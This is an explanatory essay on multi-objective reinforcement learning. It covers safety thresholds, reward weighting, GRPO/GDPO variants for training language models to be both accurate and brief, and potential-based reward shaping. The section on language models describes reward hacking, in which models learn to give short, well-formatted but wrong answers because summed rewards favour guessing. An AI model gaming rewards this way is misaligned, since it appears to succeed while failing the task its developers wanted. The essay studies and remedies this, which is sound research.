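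The note uses small constructed examples and has no experiments. Augmented states may be unnecessary when the environment is deterministic or all the reward comes at the end. The bottle robot is also a simpler case, because its total safety reward depends only on what is lying on the floor, which a camera can track in place of the reward signal. Vamplew and colleagues list this simpler state as one benefit of basing the safety reward on changes in a score.

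### Small errors and local decisions

Thresholds also make agents sensitive to errors in their Q-values. If T is −0.25, taking a second bottle is forbidden, but overestimating its safety by 0.03 makes it the preferred action. With a weighted sum, an error that small can change the choice only if the two totals are within 0.03 of each other, so the agent loses at most 0.03, but a threshold does not limit the loss in this way.

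Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, measured the effect in a problem called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, and on each leg it can go directly, go indirectly or teleport. The indirect route always succeeds but is slow, while the other two are faster and sometimes fatal. The agent should minimise average time while completing at least 88% of missions. Ding and colleagues trained 20 agents with a constant learning rate and 20 with one that fell gradually to zero.

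| Way out | Way back | Success | Average time | Runs, constant rate | Runs, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 | 13 | 20 |
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| Indirect | Teleport | 85% | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Only one agent in 40 found the best policy, shown in the first row, and two finished with a policy that misses the 88% target. When the falling learning rate removed the noise, every agent settled on the same wrong policy.

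That answer comes from deciding one step at a time. An agent that has reached planet B sees that the direct route home is faster than the indirect one and succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the 88% target. It ignores the missions that never reached B. Because it will take the risky route home, it can meet the target only by taking the slow route out.

Ding and colleagues tried three remedies. Adding a penalty for each lost ship led all 20 agents to the best policy, but none found it after the researchers inserted one extra stop on the direct route. Giving the agent statistics about all its missions also worked in all 20 runs, but failed in every run of a variant with different travel times. Making the agent choose a complete policy before take-off worked in at least 19 of 20 runs on every variant, though with a constant learning rate the noise alone reduced this to between 10 and 14.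 Choosing whole policies isn't practical for larger problems. Space Traders has only nine possible policies, but a problem with ten states and three actions has 59,049.

These results cover agents that learn Q-values and apply a nonlinear rule to average returns in an environment with chance events. Other combinations of learning method, rule and environment can work. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that its algorithms converge when objectives have a strict order of priority, and uses these algorithms to impose safety constraints.

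### Is a single reward enough?

Putting everything into one reward would avoid these drawbacks of nonlinear rules. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that maximising a single reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities, and that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single reward misses important aspects of intelligence. Vamplew also raised a safety concern in an online discussion. He thinks well-funded laboratories will probably try to build general AI by reinforcement learning, and that such an AI has no chance of serving people's interests unless it has multiple objectives.

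Part of this dispute has a mathematical answer, which depends on what "expressing a task" means. Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* studies rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If expressing a task means making one particular policy optimal, a single such reward is always enough, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the state. For example, the designer can give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action that policy would take, but this requires already knowing the right policy.

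Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter meaning, in which the reward has to rank all policies correctly. They argue that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward needs to distinguish between imperfect ones. They prove that, under this meaning, a single reward can replace several only if the preference amounts to a weighted sum. This rules out thresholds, strict priorities and maximin, except in trivial cases.

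The bottles show why. Take a threshold of −0.1 on average safety, and consider a robot that picks up the second bottle on a third of its trips. Its average returns are 38.85 and −0.09, so it passes the threshold and beats the robot that always leaves with one bottle. A robot that always takes two fails the threshold and comes last. No single reward can produce this ranking, because the robot that mixes the two behaviours would get a return somewhere between the other two. (The example also shows a drawback of limits on averages. The best policy under this rule takes the second bottle on 37% of trips, which uses up the whole allowance of breakages.)

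When the criterion scores each episode separately, u does give the agent a single objective. If the state includes past rewards, the designer can give a reward equal to u of the total when the episode ends. But this requires the augmented state, with the drawbacks described above. It also doesn't help with limits on averages, since the mixing argument still applies.

Skalse and Abate prove similar limits for attitudes to risk, contrary to what Silver and colleagues suggested. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, no reward of this kind can reproduce, across all possible histories, the scores that standard risk-averse measures give to another reward's return. They also consider instructions about what must remain possible, such as always being able to return to the starting point. A single reward can express such an instruction in one known environment but generally not in every environment.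 This is a problem if a robot must avoid irreversible damage in unfamiliar places.

### Making the safety weight large enough

A weighted sum can still produce safe behaviour in a particular problem. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, use one in a method they call *ethical embedding*. In their example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. Throwing it aside is quick but may hit a passer-by, while carrying it to a bin takes longer. The designers first write a separate ethical reward, then combine it with the agent's own reward so that the agent will put ethics first when trained with an ordinary learning algorithm. The method assumes that ethical behaviour is possible in the environment.

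In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on the ethical reward will always do this. The number of deterministic policies is finite, so the unethical ones have a smallest ethical shortfall and a largest gain in the agent's own reward. Any weight greater than that gain divided by that shortfall makes every unethical policy worse overall than an ethical one. For the choice between one bottle and two, the weight has to exceed 5.56/0.271, or about 20.5. In the experiments, a weight of only 10 raised the score to 5.61, perhaps because exploring robots spend longer in the corridor and drop more bottles. A weight of 10 would be enough if the chance of a breakage were above 42%.

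This approach addresses the practical worry about single rewards better than the theoretical one. It gets the best policy right, but it doesn't rank imperfect policies as a threshold would. It is also designed to produce the most ethical behaviour available, without allowing for a tolerable amount of harm. The required weight also depends on the environment. If the robot dropped bottles 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, the weight would have to be about 2,660 to stop it from taking the second bottle. A designer who wants no breakages therefore needs to know how likely they are before setting the weight. A threshold of zero doesn't require that knowledge, but the robot then has to estimate very small risks accurately, which is difficult with noisy Q-values.

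## Language models rewarded for both accuracy and brevity

Language models often solve hard problems better when they write out long chains of reasoning, but long answers are slow and expensive. Developers therefore reward some models for being brief as well as right. Like the weight on broken bottles, the weight on brevity is hard to choose because a suitable value depends on facts the designer may not know, in this case how often the model can solve the problem. The training algorithm also affects the outcome, and much recent research concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

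### How GRPO scores answers

The *advantage* of an answer is how much better it scored than the model's typical answer to the same prompt. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace GRPO to a drawback of an older method, proximal policy optimisation. That method trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate the typical score, which takes a lot of memory. GRPO replaces the critic with the average of a group of answers. One round of training goes like this:

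1. The model writes several answers to one prompt, often between 4 and 16.
2. A program scores each answer on each reward and adds up the scores.
3. It subtracts the group's mean total from each total.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the totals, which gives the advantage.
5. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one, within a limit on how far one update can go.

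Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The first answer is wrong and too long, so its total is 0. If the second is correct but too long, its total is 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the second answer is both correct and short, its total is 2. The mean is now 1 and the standard deviation 1.4142, but the advantages are still −0.7071 and +0.7071.

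*GDPO*, by researchers at NVIDIA, calls this *reward collapse* and argues that earning both rewards should produce a stronger training signal than earning one. In a group of two answers, the collapse affects only the size of the update. In a larger group, it also hides which reward an answer earned, because a correct long answer and a wrong short one have the same total. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding rewards before normalising them discards everything except their total.

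Leaving out step 4 would distinguish the two cases, with advantages of ±0.5 in the first and ±1 in the second, but a model trained this way failed to learn the required format when the NVIDIA researchers tried it. They used a tool-calling task, where a model has to call outside programs with the right arguments and in a set format. Over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got the format right 0% of the time without step 4, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

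### Normalising each reward first

GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, applies steps 3 and 4 to each reward separately and then adds the results. It also rescales the sums across the batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the two-answer example, a correct long answer gets 0.7071 for correctness and 0 for brevity because the two answers tie on it. A correct short answer gets 0.7071 for each, or 1.4142 in total.

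A larger group shows a more important effect. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a hard problem, and none of them is both correct and short. Before the batch rescaling, the advantages are:

| Answer | Number | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, too long | 2 | 0.75 | 1.59 |
| Wrong, short | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, too long | 6 | −1.25 | −1.33 |

GRPO gives correct answers and short wrong ones the same advantage. GDPO gives a correct answer more than twice the advantage of a short wrong one, because correct answers are rare here and so lie more standard deviations above the mean. But there are four times as many short wrong answers. Multiplying each advantage by the number of answers in the table gives the total push towards each kind. Under GRPO, the total is 6.0 for short wrong answers and 1.5 for correct ones. Under GDPO, the totals are 4.8 and 3.2. Separate normalisation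 therefore weakens the push towards short wrong answers but does not remove it.

GDPO also doesn't help when the two rewards are exact opposites. *GDPO* gives an example with three answers, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO assigns no advantage to any answer. The paper says that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward by itself. They are (0.577, 0.577, −1.155) for the first reward and (−0.577, −0.577, 1.155) for the second. With equal weights, they add up to zero for every answer, so GDPO doesn't favor any answer either.

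This isn't necessarily a fault, since a designer who values the two rewards equally has no reason to prefer any of these answers. But normalisation alone can't settle a conflict of this kind, which requires unequal weights or a different rule. Where the rewards conflict only partly, normalising them separately preserves more information. *LightningRL* (2026), which rewards a model for accuracy and speed, found that separate normalisation substantially reduced the share of answer pairs with nearly equal advantages.

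### The mathematics experiment

The NVIDIA researchers tested both algorithms on competition mathematics. They trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 problems, with 16 answers per problem. Each answer received a reward of 1 if it was correct and another 1 if it was at most 4,000 tokens long.

With both algorithms, the smallest model learned to satisfy the length limit within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps. The table gives the results on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

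| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both objectives, but all three models were more accurate on AIME before training. The untrained models also exceeded the limit most often on AIME. On the other four tests, GDPO training raised accuracy in 10 of 12 cases. Its lead over GRPO was less consistent there, since GRPO was more accurate in four of those cases and tied in another.

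The researchers then tried to give correctness priority by keeping its weight at 1 and training the 7-billion-parameter model with smaller weights on length. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

### Why a lower weight may not help

*Multi-Reward Hacking* analyses a simple model of this conflict, in which a language model can either guess or reason. A guess is always short and is correct with probability η. Reasoning satisfies both rewards with probability η; otherwise, it produces a correct long answer with probability ρ.

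If η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9 and the two rewards have equal weights, guessing earns an average of 1 for brevity and 0.1 for correctness, or 1.1 in total. Reasoning earns an average of 0.91 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, or 1.01 in total. The paper proves that GRPO's average update then leads the model to guess, even if it starts out reasoning most of the time. The same holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for achieving either, provided η and ρ are below 1.

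In this model, the problem comes from the summed reward rather than from GRPO, because guessing earns a higher total. Giving brevity a lower weight can change that. With weight w, guessing earns 0.1 + w and reasoning earns 0.91 + 0.1w, so guessing earns more only if w is above 0.9. More generally, guessing earns more whenever w is greater than ρ. A weight of 0.5 therefore favors reasoning on problems that the language model usually solves that way, but still favors guessing on problems where reasoning succeeds less than half the time.

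This may be why *Multi-Reward Hacking* found that a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. It may also help explain why only the lowest weight made a clear difference in the NVIDIA experiment, although that experiment's limit of 4,000 tokens left much more room for reasoning. *Multi-Reward Hacking* used a limit of 200 tokens in one example, which asks for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. A model trained only for correctness found the remainder in 205 tokens, while a model trained on the sum of the two rewards gave a wrong answer in eight tokens.

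*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a collapse in training that gave equal weights to accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The typical answer had become short, well formatted and wrong. Recovery is then difficult because few groups still contain a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce.

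Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to raise a reward's weight during training when that reward lags behind the others, fluctuates a lot or stops improving. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 60.7% accuracy on three mathematics tests, compared with 37.5% with fixed weights and 55.9% before training. But its average scores for format and length fell from about 94 to about 70. On a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, the method raised accuracy from 15.9% to 18.6% and the other two scores hardly changed.

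### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

A *conditional reward* pays for the easy objective only if the answer has met the hard one. For accuracy and brevity, the total becomes

correct × (1 + w × short),

where "correct" and "short" are each 0 or 1. With w = 1, a correct short answer earns 2, a correct long one earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing at any length. Like the thresholds for the bottle robot, this rule puts one objective first, and it does so separately for each answer.

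In the model with guessing and reasoning, a guess now earns η(1 + w) on average. Reasoning earns (1 − η)ρ more, so it has the higher average reward at any weight, as long as it sometimes succeeds where a guess would fail.

The NVIDIA researchers tried this rule on the 7-billion-parameter model. With GDPO, the conditional reward gave 57.7% accuracy on AIME, compared with 53.1% for the ordinary length reward, but the share of answers over the limit was 12.3% instead of 0.2%. Both results were still better than the untrained model's 55.4% accuracy and 85.6% of answers over the limit. With GRPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers were over the limit.

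These gains call for some caution. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so 4.6 percentage points is between one and two problems, although each figure averages 16 attempts at every problem. On the other four tests, GDPO's accuracy changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.9. The effect of the length weight is easier to interpret. With the conditional reward, lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of answers over the length limit, as expected.

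A second group of 16 answers suggests why the ordinary length reward can reduce accuracy even after the model has learned to be brief. Eight of these answers are correct, including the only one that is too long.

| Answer | Number | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO, conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 7 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 2.07 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 | 0.11 |
| Wrong, short | 8 | −0.85 | −0.72 | −1.82 |

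Separate normalisation magnifies the effect of rare outcomes. Earlier this helped the few correct answers, but here it penalises the one long answer almost four times as heavily as a wrong one. This controls length very well, but it discourages the model from reasoning at length on a problem that needs it. With the conditional reward, the long correct answer has a slightly positive advantage.

The conditional reward also has drawbacks. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The reward also doesn't favor shorter wrong answers over longer ones, which may account for some of the additional long answers on AIME.

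*Multi-Reward Hacking* tested a similar rule under a much more severe conflict. On Qwen3-4B, at least one of four answers was correct for 22.0% of problems when the rewards were added, compared with 58.1% under the conditional rule. Normalising each reward separately did not prevent this collapse in accuracy. The conditional rule also produced answers 44% shorter than those of a model trained only for correctness. To decide which reward should come first, the paper proposes training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the model's behaviour least. This method picked correctness in every setting tested, but most designers would already know they care more about correctness than brevity.

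There is also some support from practice. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training models on one or a few graphics processors, recommends making the reward conditional on correctness once a model starts to exploit a combination of rewards. It also lists GDPO among the ideas that failed.

### Three later remedies

Several other methods appeared later in 2026. They all change how GRPO turns rewards into advantages, but their developers disagree about what is wrong with it.

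Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, blame differences in scale. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of the separate rewards and the covariances between them, so a reward with large numbers can dominate GRPO's standard deviation. In one of their examples with three rewards, the variance of a single reward makes up 91% of the sum. CorrGRPO leaves the top of the fraction alone and replaces the covariances below it with correlations, which don't depend on scale:

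advantage = (total − mean total) / √(sum of all pairwise correlations)

Researchers were concerned about reward scale before GRPO. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) addressed it in robotics by limiting how far each objective may move the policy, instead of weighting its reward. Multiplying a reward by 100 then does not change its influence.

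CorrGRPO does not prevent reward collapse. In the two-answer example, a second answer that earns one reward has an advantage of 0.5/√1 = 0.5. If it earns both, the rewards are perfectly correlated, the four correlations add up to 4, and the advantage is 1/√4, which is also 0.5. *GDPO* describes this as a loss of information, but Hu and colleagues consider it a useful adjustment to rewards that rise together.

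Even so, CorrGRPO beat GDPO in the programming experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 55 of 228 test problems after training with CorrGRPO, compared with 37 after GDPO, 36 after GRPO and 34 before training. The gap was much narrower for the smallest model, which solved nine problems with CorrGRPO, eight with GDPO and seven with GRPO. The experiments used seven rewards, and only programs that passed every test could earn the one for speed. The results are therefore little evidence of how CorrGRPO would perform with a reward for brevity that did not depend on correctness.

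Researchers also disagree about rewards that move in opposite directions. Negative covariance makes GRPO's standard deviation smaller and its advantages larger. Hu and colleagues count this as part of the useful adjustment, while *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a fault that amplifies noise. The three-answer example with exact opposites supports the second view. If the second reward has a weight of 0.99 instead of 1, GRPO's advantages change from zero to (0.577, 0.577, −1.155), a full-sized update for a 1% difference in weight. GDPO's advantages are only about a hundredth as large before the batch rescaling. In CorrGRPO, the correlations add up to zero, so only a small constant keeps the formula from dividing by zero, and the formula as written would give enormous advantages.

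*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to models learning some rewards sooner than others. Once a model has mastered a reward, the remaining differences between answers' scores are mostly noise, and normalising each reward separately makes this noise as large as the real signal from the other rewards. For example, suppose four answers score 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 for correctness, and only the first has the right format. GDPO gives the first answer −1.22 for correctness and 1.5 for format, a total of 0.28. The second gets 1.22 and −0.5, a total of 0.72, so it ranks first because of a trivial difference in correctness.

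SAW, which stands for stage-aware dynamic weighting, sets each reward's weight in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, and recalculates the weights for every batch. When rewards are worth 0 or 1, this favours whichever reward the model earns less often. For example, if 10% of answers earn one reward and 90% earn another, the ratios are 3 and 1/3, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. SAW can be added to either GRPO or GDPO.

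In a tool-calling experiment, He and colleagues found that the model mastered correctness by about step 30 and format only later. The more superficial reward isn't always the easier one, so a designer can't safely guess which reward will need more weight. On a standard test of tool calling, SAW raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points over the same algorithm without it.

A third diagnosis is that opposing advantages cancel each other out. In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) normalise each reward separately, then discard any answer that is above average on one reward and below average on another. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that this discards useful answers. In their tool-calling data with two rewards, 23% of the discarded answers matched the correct tool calls exactly. Whether an answer is discarded also depends on the other answers in its group. When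 they enlarged the group from 4 answers to 64, the decision changed for 16% of the answers they tracked.

GPDPO, or group Pareto-dominance policy optimisation, keeps the filter but compares the discarded answers in pairs. When one answer dominates another, training raises the dominant answer's probability relative to the other's. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.8% when Xu and colleagues ranked the pairs by total reward instead.

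These methods treat the same conflict differently in the first group of 16 answers. The scales aren't comparable between methods, so only the pattern within each row matters. The SAW row assumes that the rest of the batch looks like this group.

| Method | Correct, too long (2) | Wrong, short (8) | Wrong, too long (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrGRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| SAW with GRPO | 2.12 | 0.20 | −0.97 |
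| GD²PO | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

CorrGRPO still doesn't distinguish a correct long answer from a wrong short one. SAW strongly favours the correct answers. GD²PO discards every answer that was either correct or short and learns only from those that were neither. GPDPO starts from the same row as GD²PO and adds pairs in which one answer dominates another. The two correct answers each dominate the six that failed on both counts, which gives 12 pairs. The eight short wrong answers each dominate the same six, which gives 48. GPDPO weights all pairs equally, so brevity, the easier reward, again has more influence than accuracy.

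On API-Bank, a tool-calling test with 597 questions, Xu and colleagues' smaller model answered 388 correctly with GPDPO, 373 with GD²PO, 364 with GDPO and 361 with GRPO. Each figure comes from a single trained model. When Liu and colleagues ran a comparison on API-Bank five times with other models, the standard deviations ranged from 1 to more than 6 percentage points, so GPDPO's lead of 15 questions (2.5 points) over GD²PO could be chance. Both groups also rewarded *longer* reasoning.

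The main experiments don't compare CorrGRPO, SAW and GPDPO with one another, and none of those experiments trains a model to be both accurate and brief. Pareto dominance doesn't rank a correct long answer against a wrong short one, since each is better on one reward. A designer who prefers the correct answer has to build that preference into the rewards, either by giving accuracy more weight or by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct.

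## Adding an adviser's bonus to the submarine's reward

*Reward shaping* means adding extra reward to guide an agent while it learns, and it can go badly wrong. In the bicycle experiment mentioned earlier, from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), one version of the extra reward led the agent to ride in circles and never reach the goal. Each lap brought the bicycle back to where it started with a net gain in reward. Later accounts differ on what the bonus was for. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe it as a reward for moving towards the goal, while Mannion and colleagues say it encouraged the agent to stay balanced.

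A bonus can also change a trade-off without making the submarine circle. In the convex version of Deep Sea Treasure, with a weight of 0.15 on treasure and 0.85 on time, the submarine without advice goes to the treasure worth 92, nine moves away, which scores 0.15 × 92 − 0.85 × 9 = 6.15. Suppose a treasure adviser adds 0.3 to the weighted reward for every move right or down, the directions that lead to richer treasures. The shortest route to each treasure uses only these moves, so a treasure n moves away gains 0.3n. A second adviser, who wants to save time, subtracts 0.1 for each of the same moves.

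| Moves | Treasure | No advice | Bonus of 0.3 | Bonus of 0.3, charge of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 34 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 58 | 4.45 | 5.95 | 5.45 |
| 7 | 78 | 5.75 | 7.85 | 7.15 |
| 8 | 86 | 6.10 | 8.50 | 7.70 |
| 9 | 92 | 6.15 | 8.85 | 7.95 |
| 13 | 112 | 5.75 | 9.65 | 8.35 |
| 14 | 116 | 5.50 | 9.70 | 8.30 |
| 17 | 122 | 3.85 | 8.95 | 7.25 |
| 19 | 124 | 2.45 | 8.15 | 6.25 |

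With only the treasure adviser's bonus, the submarine goes to the treasure worth 116. Adding the second adviser's charge brings it back to the one worth 112. A charge of 0.3 would cancel the bonus and return the submarine to its original choice, the treasure worth 92, and a charge of 0.4 would send it to the one worth 86.

The bonus lowers the penalty for a move from 0.85 to 0.55. An unadvised submarine would make the same trade-off with a treasure weight of 0.15/(0.15 + 0.55), or about 0.214. So the treasure adviser has in effect changed the weights, although the designer's setting is still 0.15. If both advisers can choose the size of their bonuses, the result depends on which of them offers the larger one, even if neither knows anything about the sea floor.

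A large enough bonus also brings back the bicycle's problem. With a bonus of 2, moving right and then left again earns 2 and loses 1.70 to the time penalty, for a net gain of 0.30. Repeating this until the limit of 1,000 moves scores 150, compared with 40.45 for going to the farthest treasure.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed the standard remedy in 1999. The adviser gives each state a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, and the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

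F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose each cell's potential is 0.3 times its distance from the start, and there is no discounting. A move right or down still earns 0.3, but a move left or up now costs 0.3, so going back and forth earns nothing.

The state that ends the episode has a potential of zero, so the submarine loses all the bonus it has collected when it reaches that state. On the way to the treasure worth 116, it gains 0.3 on each of the first 13 moves and loses 3.9 on the last. The total bonus is zero for every treasure, so the submarine again chooses the one worth 92.

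The general argument adds up the bonuses over an episode of H steps. For a single objective c, the discounted total is

Σ γᵗ [γΦ_c(sₜ₊₁) − Φ_c(sₜ)] = γᴴΦ_c(s_H) − Φ_c(s₀), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel (a telescoping sum). If the final potential is zero, only −Φ_c(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state alone.

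Mannion and colleagues use this result to prove that shaping keeps the same policies on the Pareto front. Each objective c can have its own potential Φ_c, which changes every policy's value on that objective by the same amount, −Φ_c(s₀), so a policy that dominated another before shaping still does. On a graph of time against treasure, the whole front shifts without changing shape. The proof also covers a single potential added to the weighted sum.

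Individual decisions don't change either, because the bonus lowers the best achievable Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that no other kind of bonus based on single transitions is guaranteed to be harmless in every environment, though other kinds can be harmless in particular ones.

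Two advisers can each supply a potential. The sum of two potentials is also a potential, so the advisers can't change which policies are best, however strongly they disagree. This suits advisers who know something about the route. It doesn't help an adviser who wants a different trade-off, such as the school that wanted safer crossings, because that requires different weights.

### Why the final potential has to be zero

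If the final potential isn't set to zero, the term γᴴΦ_c(s_H) stays in the sum, and it depends on where the episode ends. In the submarine example, a treasure n moves away would have a potential of 0.3n, and nothing would later subtract that amount. The sum would equal the treasure adviser's original bonus, so the submarine would go to 116 again. Circling would earn nothing, but the bonus would still change the trade-off.

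This is easy to get wrong because giving a good ending a high potential seems natural. In one set of potentials that Mannion and colleagues designed, each treasure's cell has a potential equal to the treasure's value, so every treasure would count twice without a correction. They recommend adding an extra state with zero potential, which the agent enters after the episode's last step and where it receives only the shaping reward. An episode that stops at a time limit needs the same treatment, wherever the submarine is. Tasks that never end need no correction if the potentials are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, because γᴴ approaches zero.

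The bottle robot's safety reward was also the change in a score given to each state, but it was meant to affect behaviour. It could do so because nothing reset the score at the end, so a bottle left on the floor permanently reduced the robot's total reward by 1.

### Good and poor advice in practice

Mannion and colleagues tested two sets of potentials on both versions of Deep Sea Treasure. The good set guided the submarine along the sea floor, with potentials rising from 6 at the start to 118 just above the farthest treasure. They designed the poor set to draw the submarine towards the top right corner, far from any treasure.

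Good advice made learning considerably faster and poor advice made it slower, but the agents ended up with the same policies as they did without advice, two in the original problem and all ten in the convex one. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping Preserves Pareto Optimal Policies* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017), a short account of the convex experiment, reports that even the badly advised agents had found all ten after 1,200 of the 3,000 training episodes.

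Advice can speed up learning by showing the agent sooner whether a move was good. Forbes and colleagues note that Ng and colleagues suggested using the best achievable value of each state as its potential. With a treasure weight of 0.15, that value is 6.15 at the submarine's start and 7.00 one cell to the right. The reward plus the bonus for moving right is then −0.85 + 7.00 − 6.15 = 0. For moving down, to the treasure worth 1, it is −0.70 − 6.15 = −6.85, so the mistake is clear after one move. Someone who knew all these values would not need to train an agent, so real advisers supply rough estimates.

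### Power generators that learn together

The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn at once. Mannion and colleagues studied ten electricity generators that had to meet demand over 24 hours with low fuel costs and low emissions. Nine agents each controlled one generator, and the tenth made up any shortfall. All nine agents received the same reward, a weighted sum of cost, emissions and a penalty for pushing the tenth generator beyond its limits.

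The researchers compared three sets of potentials. One encouraged every agent to choose high power, one encouraged low power, and a mixed set encouraged low power in four generators and high power in five. In the first experiment, the agents trained for 20,000 simulated days. In the second, they ran continuously for 480,000 simulated hours, and the researchers measured total cost and emissions over the second half. Each figure below is an average over 30 runs. The agents aim to minimize both objectives, so a lower hypervolume is better here.

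| Advice | Hypervolume, first experiment (× 10¹¹) | Cost, second experiment ($ billion) | Emissions, second experiment (billion lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High power | 9.86 | 27.54 | 3.89 |
| Mixed | 9.99 | 27.97 | 3.82 |
| None | 10.57 | 28.24 | 4.06 |
| Low power | 12.66 | 29.59 | 5.68 |

Bad advice did lasting damage here. The agents advised to use low power produced 40% more emissions than the unadvised ones, probably because the tenth generator had to produce more power. Advice also affected the trade-off between cost and emissions. The high-power potentials gave the lowest cost, and the mixed ones gave the lowest emissions. The gap between those two was not statistically significant in the first experiment, but both gaps in the second were.

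This doesn't contradict the theorem. In a game with several players, the usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no player can benefit by changing policy alone. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. But a game can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two generators each receive 10 if both choose high power, 8 if both choose low power, and 0 if they differ. Both matching choices are equilibria, and early advice to choose low power can lead the pair to settle there and receive 8 each instead of 10.

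The agents in the first experiment kept choosing randomly 5% of the time and may not have reached an equilibrium, so slower learning may explain some of the difference. Even so, Mannion and colleagues suggest that designers could use potentials to express preferences between objectives. If that works, an adviser could do the same without changing any weight.

### Thresholds and unfinished training

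Even with one agent, the theorem guarantees only that comparisons between policies stay the same. Their values may change, and a threshold rule depends on those values. Suppose the submarine should find at least 100 units of treasure in as little time as possible. It chooses the treasure worth 112, which is 13 moves away, because the closer ones are all worth less than 100.

An adviser now gives the starting cell a potential of −20 on the treasure objective. Shaping subtracts the starting potential, so it adds 20 to every policy's treasure value. The treasure worth 86 now appears worth 106, and the submarine goes there because it is only eight moves away. The bonus shifts the Pareto front without changing its shape, which leaves the threshold in the wrong place relative to it.

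The designer can fix this by raising the threshold to 120. If the submarine applies the rule again at every step, the threshold has to change from cell to cell, because each state's Q-values are off by that state's potential. It's simpler to add Φ(s) back to the Q-values before comparing them with 100.

Bad advice can also leave the agent with a poor policy if training stops early. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, in ordinary Q-learning, shaping with a potential is equivalent to starting the Q-table at Φ(s) instead of zero. As Bahrpeyma notes, an agent trained either way behaves identically if it chooses actions based only on the differences between Q-values. The advice therefore acts as a first guess, which enough experience will correct if it is wrong.

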